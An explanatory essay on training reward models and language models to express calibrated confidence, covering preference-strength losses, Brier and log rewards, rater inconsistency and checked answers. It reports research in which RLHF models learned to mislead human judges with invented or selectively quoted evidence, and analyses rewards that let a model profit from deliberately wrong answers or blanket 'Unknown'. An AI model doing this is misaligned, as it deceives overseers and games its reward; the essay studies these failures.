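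Treating agreement among raters as a measure of how much better one reply is confuses the strength of a preference with confidence in it. If two replies are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, nearly every rater will choose the clean one, so the model will score it much higher even though it is only slightly better. If two replies disagree about whether it is safe to take two medicines together, one is far better, but raters who don't know which is right will split evenly, and the model will score them the same. A chatbot trained on these scores would be rewarded more for fixing its spelling than for getting the medicines right.

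Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the problem by adding a noise level q, which varies with the question:

P(A chosen over B) = σ((r_A − r_B) / q)

A gap of 1 with noise of 1 and a gap of 3 with noise of 3 both give a 73% choice rate. Choices alone can be used to estimate only the ratio of gap to noise, so a developer needs other information, such as ratings of preference strength, to learn the size of the gap.

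### One slight preference, three formulas

Suppose a rater finds reply A "slightly better" than B, and the reward model currently scores A one point higher. Write d for this gap. Ordinary training minimises −ln σ(d), which falls as the gap widens. Developers have added the rater's rating in three ways:

margin: loss = −ln σ(d − m)

soft target: loss = −p × ln σ(d) − (1 − p) × ln σ(−d)

weight: loss = −w × ln σ(d)

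*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists values that developers have used. A rating of "slightly better" gets a margin of 1, a soft target of 75% and a weight of 1, while the strongest rating gets a margin of 3, a soft target of 95% and a weight of 3. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap wider when d is 1.

| Loss | Push for "slightly better" | Push for the strongest rating | Gap at which the push stops |
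|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.27 | 0.27 | never |
| Margin | 0.50 | 0.88 | never |
| Soft target | 0.02 | 0.22 | 1.1 or 2.9 |
| Weight | 0.27 | 0.81 | never |

Only the soft target stops training from pushing the two responses' scores further apart once they reflect a slight preference. The margin pushes the scores apart harder than ordinary training does, even when the rater sees little difference between the responses.

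The losses also lead to different probabilities when raters disagree. Suppose 75% of raters choose A, 25% choose B, and all of them say "slightly". Ordinary training gives A 75%, and so does weighting, because every vote has the same weight. The margin raises A to 86%. The soft target lowers it to 62.5%, the average of the probabilities assigned to the raters. That is too low as a forecast of the next rater's choice. If the minority had given the strongest rating, their votes would count three times as much, and weighting would give A 50%.

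A developer, not the raters, chose these numbers. A judgment of "slightly better" becomes a 75% target whether the rater is certain that A is slightly better or only inclined to think so.

### What strength ratings have gained

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's raters used a four-step scale. The lowest step, "negligibly better/ unsure", grouped raters who saw almost no difference with raters who couldn't tell which reply was better. The researchers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four steps, and margins a third as large. The table shows how often the reward model agreed with raters.

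| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The average gain was about half a point, and the large margin slightly hurt accuracy on the pairs that raters were least sure about. Margins also pushed scores towards two extremes. Reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes, so the researchers saw this as a reason to work on calibrating rewards.

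Weights did better in a test in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two replies, ordinary training and margins both scored 91.5%, and weights of 1, 2 and 3 scored 92.7%. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the weighted loss for this reason. The choice of weights is fairly arbitrary, though. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a recipe that uses weights of 1, 3 and 10 and has GPT-4o, rather than a person, judge the strength of each preference.

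Before training, Wang and colleagues also removed most of the raters' doubt by dropping the 10% of pairs whose ratings were too far apart and the 22% whose ratings averaged about zero. Agreement on the direction and strength of preferences, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 in the raw ratings to 0.88. The gain from weighting therefore shows that strength is useful on pairs where raters broadly agree, but not how to use the pairs they found hard.

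Soft labels represent uncertainty more directly. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tested them in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on choices between replies without a separate reward model. Soft labels gave consistently better results than binary ones because they limited over-optimisation. The standard soft-label loss matched the distribution of preferences much better than a variant based on geometric averages but produced worse text, so a model can become better at predicting preferences without writing better replies.

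Afsharrad and colleagues compared all three methods on the same data. They also tested a method that learns thresholds along the scale of score gaps to separate the ratings. The probability of "slightly better" is the chance that the gap plus random noise falls between two of these thresholds. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.5 and the gap is 1, that chance is about 24%. The table shows average RewardBench scores.

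| Base model and training data | Margin | Soft target | Weight | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2% | 72.2% | 75.7% | 84.3% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 74.9% | 69.4% | 80.0% | 77.9% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8% | 80.7% | 78.1% | 76.8% |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 77.1% | 80.5% | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 72.7% | 69.9% | 75.6% | 74.9% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 70.7% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 76.4% |

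None of the three older methods is consistently best. Across both benchmarks, weights came first among them five times, margins four times and soft targets three times. Learned thresholds had the best score in three of the six rows. The table has no column for ordinary training, so it can't show how much the strength ratings helped.

In a separate comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues found that a Llama reward model made 433 errors with ordinary training and 282 with learned thresholds. The average score gap on its errors also fell, from 3.8 to 0.5. They take this to mean that the remaining errors are less confident, but the method may also shrink all the scores, which would by itself narrow the gaps on errors.

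Khorasani and colleagues tested margins in DPO. On 800 prompts, a chatbot with 8 billion parameters trained with margins beat one trained without them 54.8% of the time. For a smaller chatbot the figure was 50.6%, no better than chance. Their own method also estimates a noise level for each prompt and adjusts for the length of replies. With the larger chatbot, it won 65.3% of the time, compared with 56.6% when they fixed the noise level. This suggests that training should be gentler on some prompts than on others. But the estimated noise may reflect the difficulty of the task or errors in the auxiliary models as well as raters' doubt. Another limitation is that the judge was a Skywork reward model, from a family that penalised hedges heavily in Fein and colleagues' tests.

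### Does strength predict agreement?

The strength of a preference could still indicate confidence if raters agree more often about strong preferences. Khorasani and colleagues checked this in HelpSteer3 by setting aside one rater's judgment of each pair of replies and looking at cases where all the others chose the same reply. That rater agreed with the others 96.4% of the time when their preference was weak, and 100% of the time when it was moderate or strong.

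The 100% may come from how the dataset was built. Wang and colleagues discarded any pair in HelpSteer2 whose three closest ratings spanned more than two steps. If HelpSteer3 followed the same rule, two raters who called A "better" (+2) could never appear beside a third who called B "slightly better" (−1), because those ratings are three steps apart. The only disagreements left in the dataset would then be between weak preferences. Khorasani and colleagues say that the test doesn't establish calibration, and agreement between raters also wouldn't show that they were right.

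### Fifty thousand single votes

A developer can also learn how divided people are without asking anyone about strength or confidence. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judge models, which compare replies in place of human raters, to state the share of people who would prefer reply B. They spent the same budget of 50,000 votes in two ways. One set had 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, and the judge learned to write the vote share as a number. The other had 50,000 pairs with one vote each, and the judge learned by reinforcement from a Brier reward:

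reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the judge's stated probability that the single vote went to B, and y is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise. Answers without a readable probability received no reward. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the judge does best on average by reporting the share of votes that go to B, even though each answer is scored against a single vote.

Gemini-2.5-Flash, an AI model, cast the votes while playing randomly chosen personas, such as a safety advocate, a champion of concision or an everyday user, so the "share of people" was actually the share of its personas. The table shows the squared error of two judges on 1,000 new pairs with ten such votes each, where lower is better.

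| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training, judge states a probability | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| No training, temperature scaling of the judge's output | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| 5,000 pairs with ten votes each | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| 50,000 pairs with one vote each, log reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |
| 50,000 pairs with one vote each, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |

Training on single votes with the Brier reward worked best for both judges. Gemma's squared error was 0.076, so its answers were typically off by 28 percentage points, compared with 31 after training on ten votes per pair. Temperature scaling, which fits only one number, also beat the ten-vote training for Gemma.

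The two sets differed in training method as well as in the number of pairs. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 pairs, and it still did worse than with 50,000 single votes. They attribute this to the greater variety of prompts in the larger set. This fits the averaging rule, since a model that pools similar items can cancel much of the noise in single votes. The choice of reward also matters, because with the log reward Qwen did slightly worse on 50,000 single votes than with ordinary training on 5,000 vote shares.

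Li and colleagues also report calibration error, but they left out ties and scored it against the majority's choice, which penalises a judge for correctly reporting a 60/40 split. In their test on 1,000 pairs, each labelled by three human raters, the Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That is encouraging, but it tests the judge's verdicts rather than its probabilities.

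### Is a stated probability worth the money?

These results suggest that buying one vote on each of many pairs is better than buying many votes on a few, at least for a developer who wants to predict how people will choose. They don't show that stated probabilities are poor value, because no rater in the study gave one.

It depends on how long raters take to give a probability. Suppose 70% of people would choose B, and a rater's stated probability is typically biased by 10 points with a random error of 15 points, as in the earlier break-even example. Its squared error is about 0.03, compared with 0.21 for a single vote, so one probability is about as accurate as the average of six votes on the same pair. CIFAR-10S judgments took about 18 times as long as simple votes, and at that rate votes would be a better use of raters' time. In the jackhammer study, asking for confidence added only about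 10% to the time, and at that rate probabilities would be much better. As in the break-even example, the advantage of probabilities shrinks as the dataset grows.

The question on the form would also have to be about the right probability. "How likely is another person to prefer B?" has the same target as Li and colleagues' judges, but people have been poor at such guesses. "How likely is B's medical advice to be correct?" is about accuracy instead, and preference votes cannot replace a good answer to it, however many are collected.

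### When there is no settled preference

All these methods assume that the rater has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often make one up on the spot or answer without having any. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, scoring one 100 for harm and the other 0.

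Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings that one person gave to two very similar items on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, and in 36% in PluriHarms, a collection of harm ratings. The researchers then classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical items in PRISM and judged that 57% reflected no real preference and 32% a preference the rater had formed on the spot. These last two percentages don't apply to ratings in general, because the researchers classified only inconsistent ratings.

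In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters also gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average than those of the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A weight or soft target based on strength wouldn't correct this, since a rater can give an extreme score without a settled view.

The new verdicts may not be better. Someone who rates almost everything at 95 will rarely be inconsistent by 15 points, so the filter may favour severe raters over thoughtful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also acknowledge that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, which a probability can represent.

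A developer could distinguish some of these cases by showing each rater a few pairs twice, and asking separately how much better the chosen reply is and how sure the rater is. If raters who say they are sure usually repeat their choice, their confidence at least measures something stable. But a rater who always reads "helpful" as "polite" would also pass this test, despite not answering the question the developer meant to ask.

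## When is a checked answer a better teacher than a rater's probability?

A developer who can check whether an answer is right doesn't need a rater to estimate its probability. The developer can instead train the model by scoring its stated confidence against the result. Since 2025 this method has made models much better calibrated, usually with little loss of accuracy. Raters still matter for questions whose answers nobody can check. Calibration learned on checkable questions may not carry over to these, but a rater who lacks knowledge the model has can train it to express the wrong confidence.

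### A reward for honest confidence

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence after its answer and subtract a Brier penalty:

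reward = y − (q − y)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The average reward depends on the confidence the model states:

at 60%: 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36

at 100%: 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.20

The usual reward averages 0.6 in both cases, so it doesn't encourage the model to state its honest confidence. When the reward also scores the stated confidence q, an answer with probability p of being right earns p² − (q − p)² on average. For any given answer, this is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its honest confidence. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

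Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that low confidence would often be justified.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
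| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that predicts errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness must have reported near certainty on every answer, since its accuracy and ECE add up to 100%. The calibration reward removed almost all of this overconfidence and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also raised the AUC well above its starting level, whereas Leng and colleagues' corrections to preference training did not. Training on checked answers thus improved both the model's overall level of confidence and how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

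On mathematics, the calibration reward cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. A second model trained to predict errors matched that ECE and had a higher AUC (0.78 against 0.67), but this approach requires a developer to train and run two models.

The model also wrote out its reasons for doubt before stating a confidence. When Damani and colleagues left this step out at test time, the ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the step to the model trained only on correctness lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

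### Why rewarding correctness inflates confidence

Suppose a kind of photograph shows a truck in 75% of cases and a van in the rest, and a model answers "truck" 60% of the time and "van" 40% of the time. It is right 55% of the time. If it always answered "truck", it would be right 75% of the time, so a correctness reward pushes the probability of "truck" towards 100%. This maximizes accuracy, but the model's output probability no longer reflects the 25% of cases in which it is wrong.

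In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) contrast this with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. Fine-tuning moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data, here 75%, whereas reinforcement learning keeps raising the probability of any answer that earns even slightly more than the average reward. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed this effect during training on mathematics problems, where one model's average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%.

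Xie and colleagues trained copies of another model on the same data in three ways. Its ECE was 0.163 at the start, 0.034 after fine-tuning, 0.135 after reinforcement learning and 0.117 after direct preference optimisation. They attribute the slight improvements from the last two methods to higher accuracy. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that fine-tuning on checked answers repairs overconfidence than that reinforcement learning causes it. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which reinforcement learning gave about 3% higher accuracy than fine-tuning but left most confidences close to 100%.

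Adding a calibration term to the reward can reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that models trained with Damani and colleagues' reward were noticeably less accurate on competition mathematics than models trained on correctness alone. They argue that accuracy and calibration conflict while a model is overconfident, because its more confident outputs tend to be right. Training that favours right answers therefore also raises confidence, when calibration requires lowering it. This finding is compatible with the formula above, which describes the best possible result and not how training gets there.

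One remedy is to reward the reasoning only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration. The confidence target also reflects how many of the model's attempts at the same question succeeded, which is less noisy than a single result. This method reduced one model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary training.

Another obstacle is that reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values a model outputs during training. If a model always states 90% or 100%, it can't learn that 60% would have received a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore proposes fine-tuning the model on a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning.

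### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

A model rewarded only for calibration can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Tan, Lin and colleagues trained a small model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero (*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, 2026).

A bonus for correctness doesn't stop a model from giving deliberately wrong answers if the penalty is too large. If the Brier penalty is doubled, an honest answer with probability p of being right scores p − 2p(1 − p) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores zero, so the model does better by giving one whenever it would probably get the question wrong. With a log penalty, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever p is below about 65%.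 The table shows the small model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The second row is Damani and colleagues' reward, which never gives a higher score for a deliberate error. But it gives the model little reason to attempt very hard questions. An answer with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05², or 0.0025, on average, which is hardly more than the zero it would get for writing "Unknown" at 0% confidence.

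Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, ran into this problem when they trained a model to forecast news events, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. They then added one point to the reward for each right answer, which raises the average reward for the 5% guess to 0.0525. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved without worsening the Brier score.

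Rewards that never favour a wrong answer still differ in how much they penalize overconfidence. Tan and colleagues rank several of these rewards from overconfident to underconfident. The next table applies their formulas to an answer with a 60% chance of being right and shows how much average reward the model loses by stating 40% or 80% instead of 60%.

| Reward, from overconfident to underconfident | Loss from stating 40% | Loss from stating 80% |
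|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Underconfidence-4" | 0.043 | 0.065 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.038 | 0.077 |

All these rewards except the first are highest for the honest 60%, so the differences between them matter only when a model can't learn the exact figure. In the experiments, the models' errors generally followed the predicted order. The main exception was a model that often failed to put its answers in the required format. A developer of a medical chatbot might reasonably choose a reward near the bottom of the table.

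The log score is safer when the model only has to give the probability of an event, because the model gives no separate answer that it could deliberately get wrong. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several scores on 965 new forecasting questions. Training with any of them improved calibration. Training with the log score gave the lowest ECE, and training with the Brier score gave the best Brier score.

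### Does calibration carry over?

Calibration learned on one kind of checkable question partly carries over to others. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA and tested it on six datasets it had not trained on. Its expected calibration error on those datasets was 0.21, less than half that of the model trained only on correctness, but seven times its error of 0.03 on familiar questions. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on new kinds of question is often still high, and that the model may be very confident in several answers that contradict each other.

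A separate model or probe that estimates confidence may work less well on unfamiliar tasks. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that these estimators could improve calibration on familiar tasks but didn't consistently do so on unfamiliar programming and factual questions.

Forecasting questions make good training material because their answers eventually become known, and nobody could have known them in advance. Chandak and colleagues generated about 50,000 questions from news articles, and training on them also improved calibration on general tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning. *Future-as-Label* (2026) likewise trained a model on real outcomes and found that the improvement held on 293 questions other people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus.

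Some forecasts resolve too late to be useful for training. Chandak and colleagues tested their model on questions about events up to 2028 by checking whether its probabilities were consistent with each other. A model that gives a party a 70% chance of winning an election and a 50% chance of not winning it contradicts itself, and a gambler could profit from the difference. Training improved the model's score on this kind of test by 44%. Earlier research found that consistency goes with better forecasting, but consistent probabilities can still be wrong. A model could give a party a 70% chance of winning and a 30% chance of not winning when the party has no chance.

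None of these results covers questions that nobody can ever check, such as whether a rejected research plan would have worked. A model may make kinds of mistakes on those questions that it never made in training. The best available test is probably to train a model on topics where answers arrive quickly, record its confidence on a different topic, and check it once the answers are known.

Questions about human opinion need a different target, because a model that has learned how often its answers are right still hasn't learned how many people would agree with them. Ni and colleagues found that models trained with correctness rewards predict contested votes worse, but this doesn't directly test calibration training, since those rewards didn't score confidence. For these questions, a developer can score the model against individual votes, as Li and colleagues did with simulated voters, without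 asking raters for probabilities.

### Raters who check the answers

Many checked answers are themselves human judgments, made with more time or better information. For example, the reading test QuALITY takes its correct answers from three to five people who worked without a time limit. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) used labels from high-quality raters to test an AI fact-checker and found its confidence fairly well calibrated against those labels.

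Tan and colleagues warn that mistakes in checking affect the confidence a model learns. If a model is right 90% of the time and the checker misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, then 82% of the answers pass, and the model learns to state 82% confidence. A developer may therefore do better to pay for a few careful verdicts than for many quick probabilities. Raters' probabilities are most useful when an answer can't be checked in time, such as whether a policy will have worked by 2040. Even then, the developer could recalibrate them using the same raters' forecasts of nearer events.

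### When the rater knows less than the model

Suppose a model gets 95% of a certain kind of tax question right, and raters who don't know tax law say 50% for every answer. If the model is trained on their probabilities, it learns to state 50%. Its Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.0475 if it stated 95%. Recalibration could turn the raters' 50% into 95%, but it couldn't show which 5% of the answers are wrong.

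Letting raters say that they don't know would at least keep this false doubt out of the training data. The raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* could choose "Can't confidently assess", although the instructions asked them to avoid it.

Misplaced trust is more dangerous, because if raters give 90% to a persuasive wrong answer and 50% to a right one they can't follow, a chatbot trained to earn high ratings will learn to be persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in models from 2023 in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students ten minutes to judge each program. The judges rated their confidence that the output was correct from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as acceptance.

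| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. On the passages, judges also assigned 100% confidence to more wrong answers, often because the model had invented evidence or quoted it selectively.

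Wen and colleagues warn that those confidence figures are not real probabilities. For judgments about programs, students were paid $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong at full confidence, and $4 or $2 at the next level down. A student who was 60% sure could expect $5.80 for claiming full confidence and $3.20 for choosing the lower level, so the payments rewarded students for exaggerating their confidence.

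A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), found serious problems in the training. The reward models for the passage task never received the passages, and the chatbot received versions cut so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The chatbot could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could improve only by becoming more convincing. When the critics supplied the full text, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three settings and used no human judges.

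The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it does resemble training by a rater who can't check the answer. An uninformed judge doesn't always make a model worse, though. When the critics kept the newer model but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. Training on checked answers may therefore make a model's mistakes both rarer and easier for raters to catch.

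*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) had 19 undergraduates judge answers to 40 competition-level mathematics problems to find out which AI judges behave most like people. *Human-AI Complementarity* studied raters who check facts with an AI assistant. Both of these more recent studies had people judge a fixed set of material, so neither repeats Wen and colleagues' comparison of how well people judge a model before and after RLHF.
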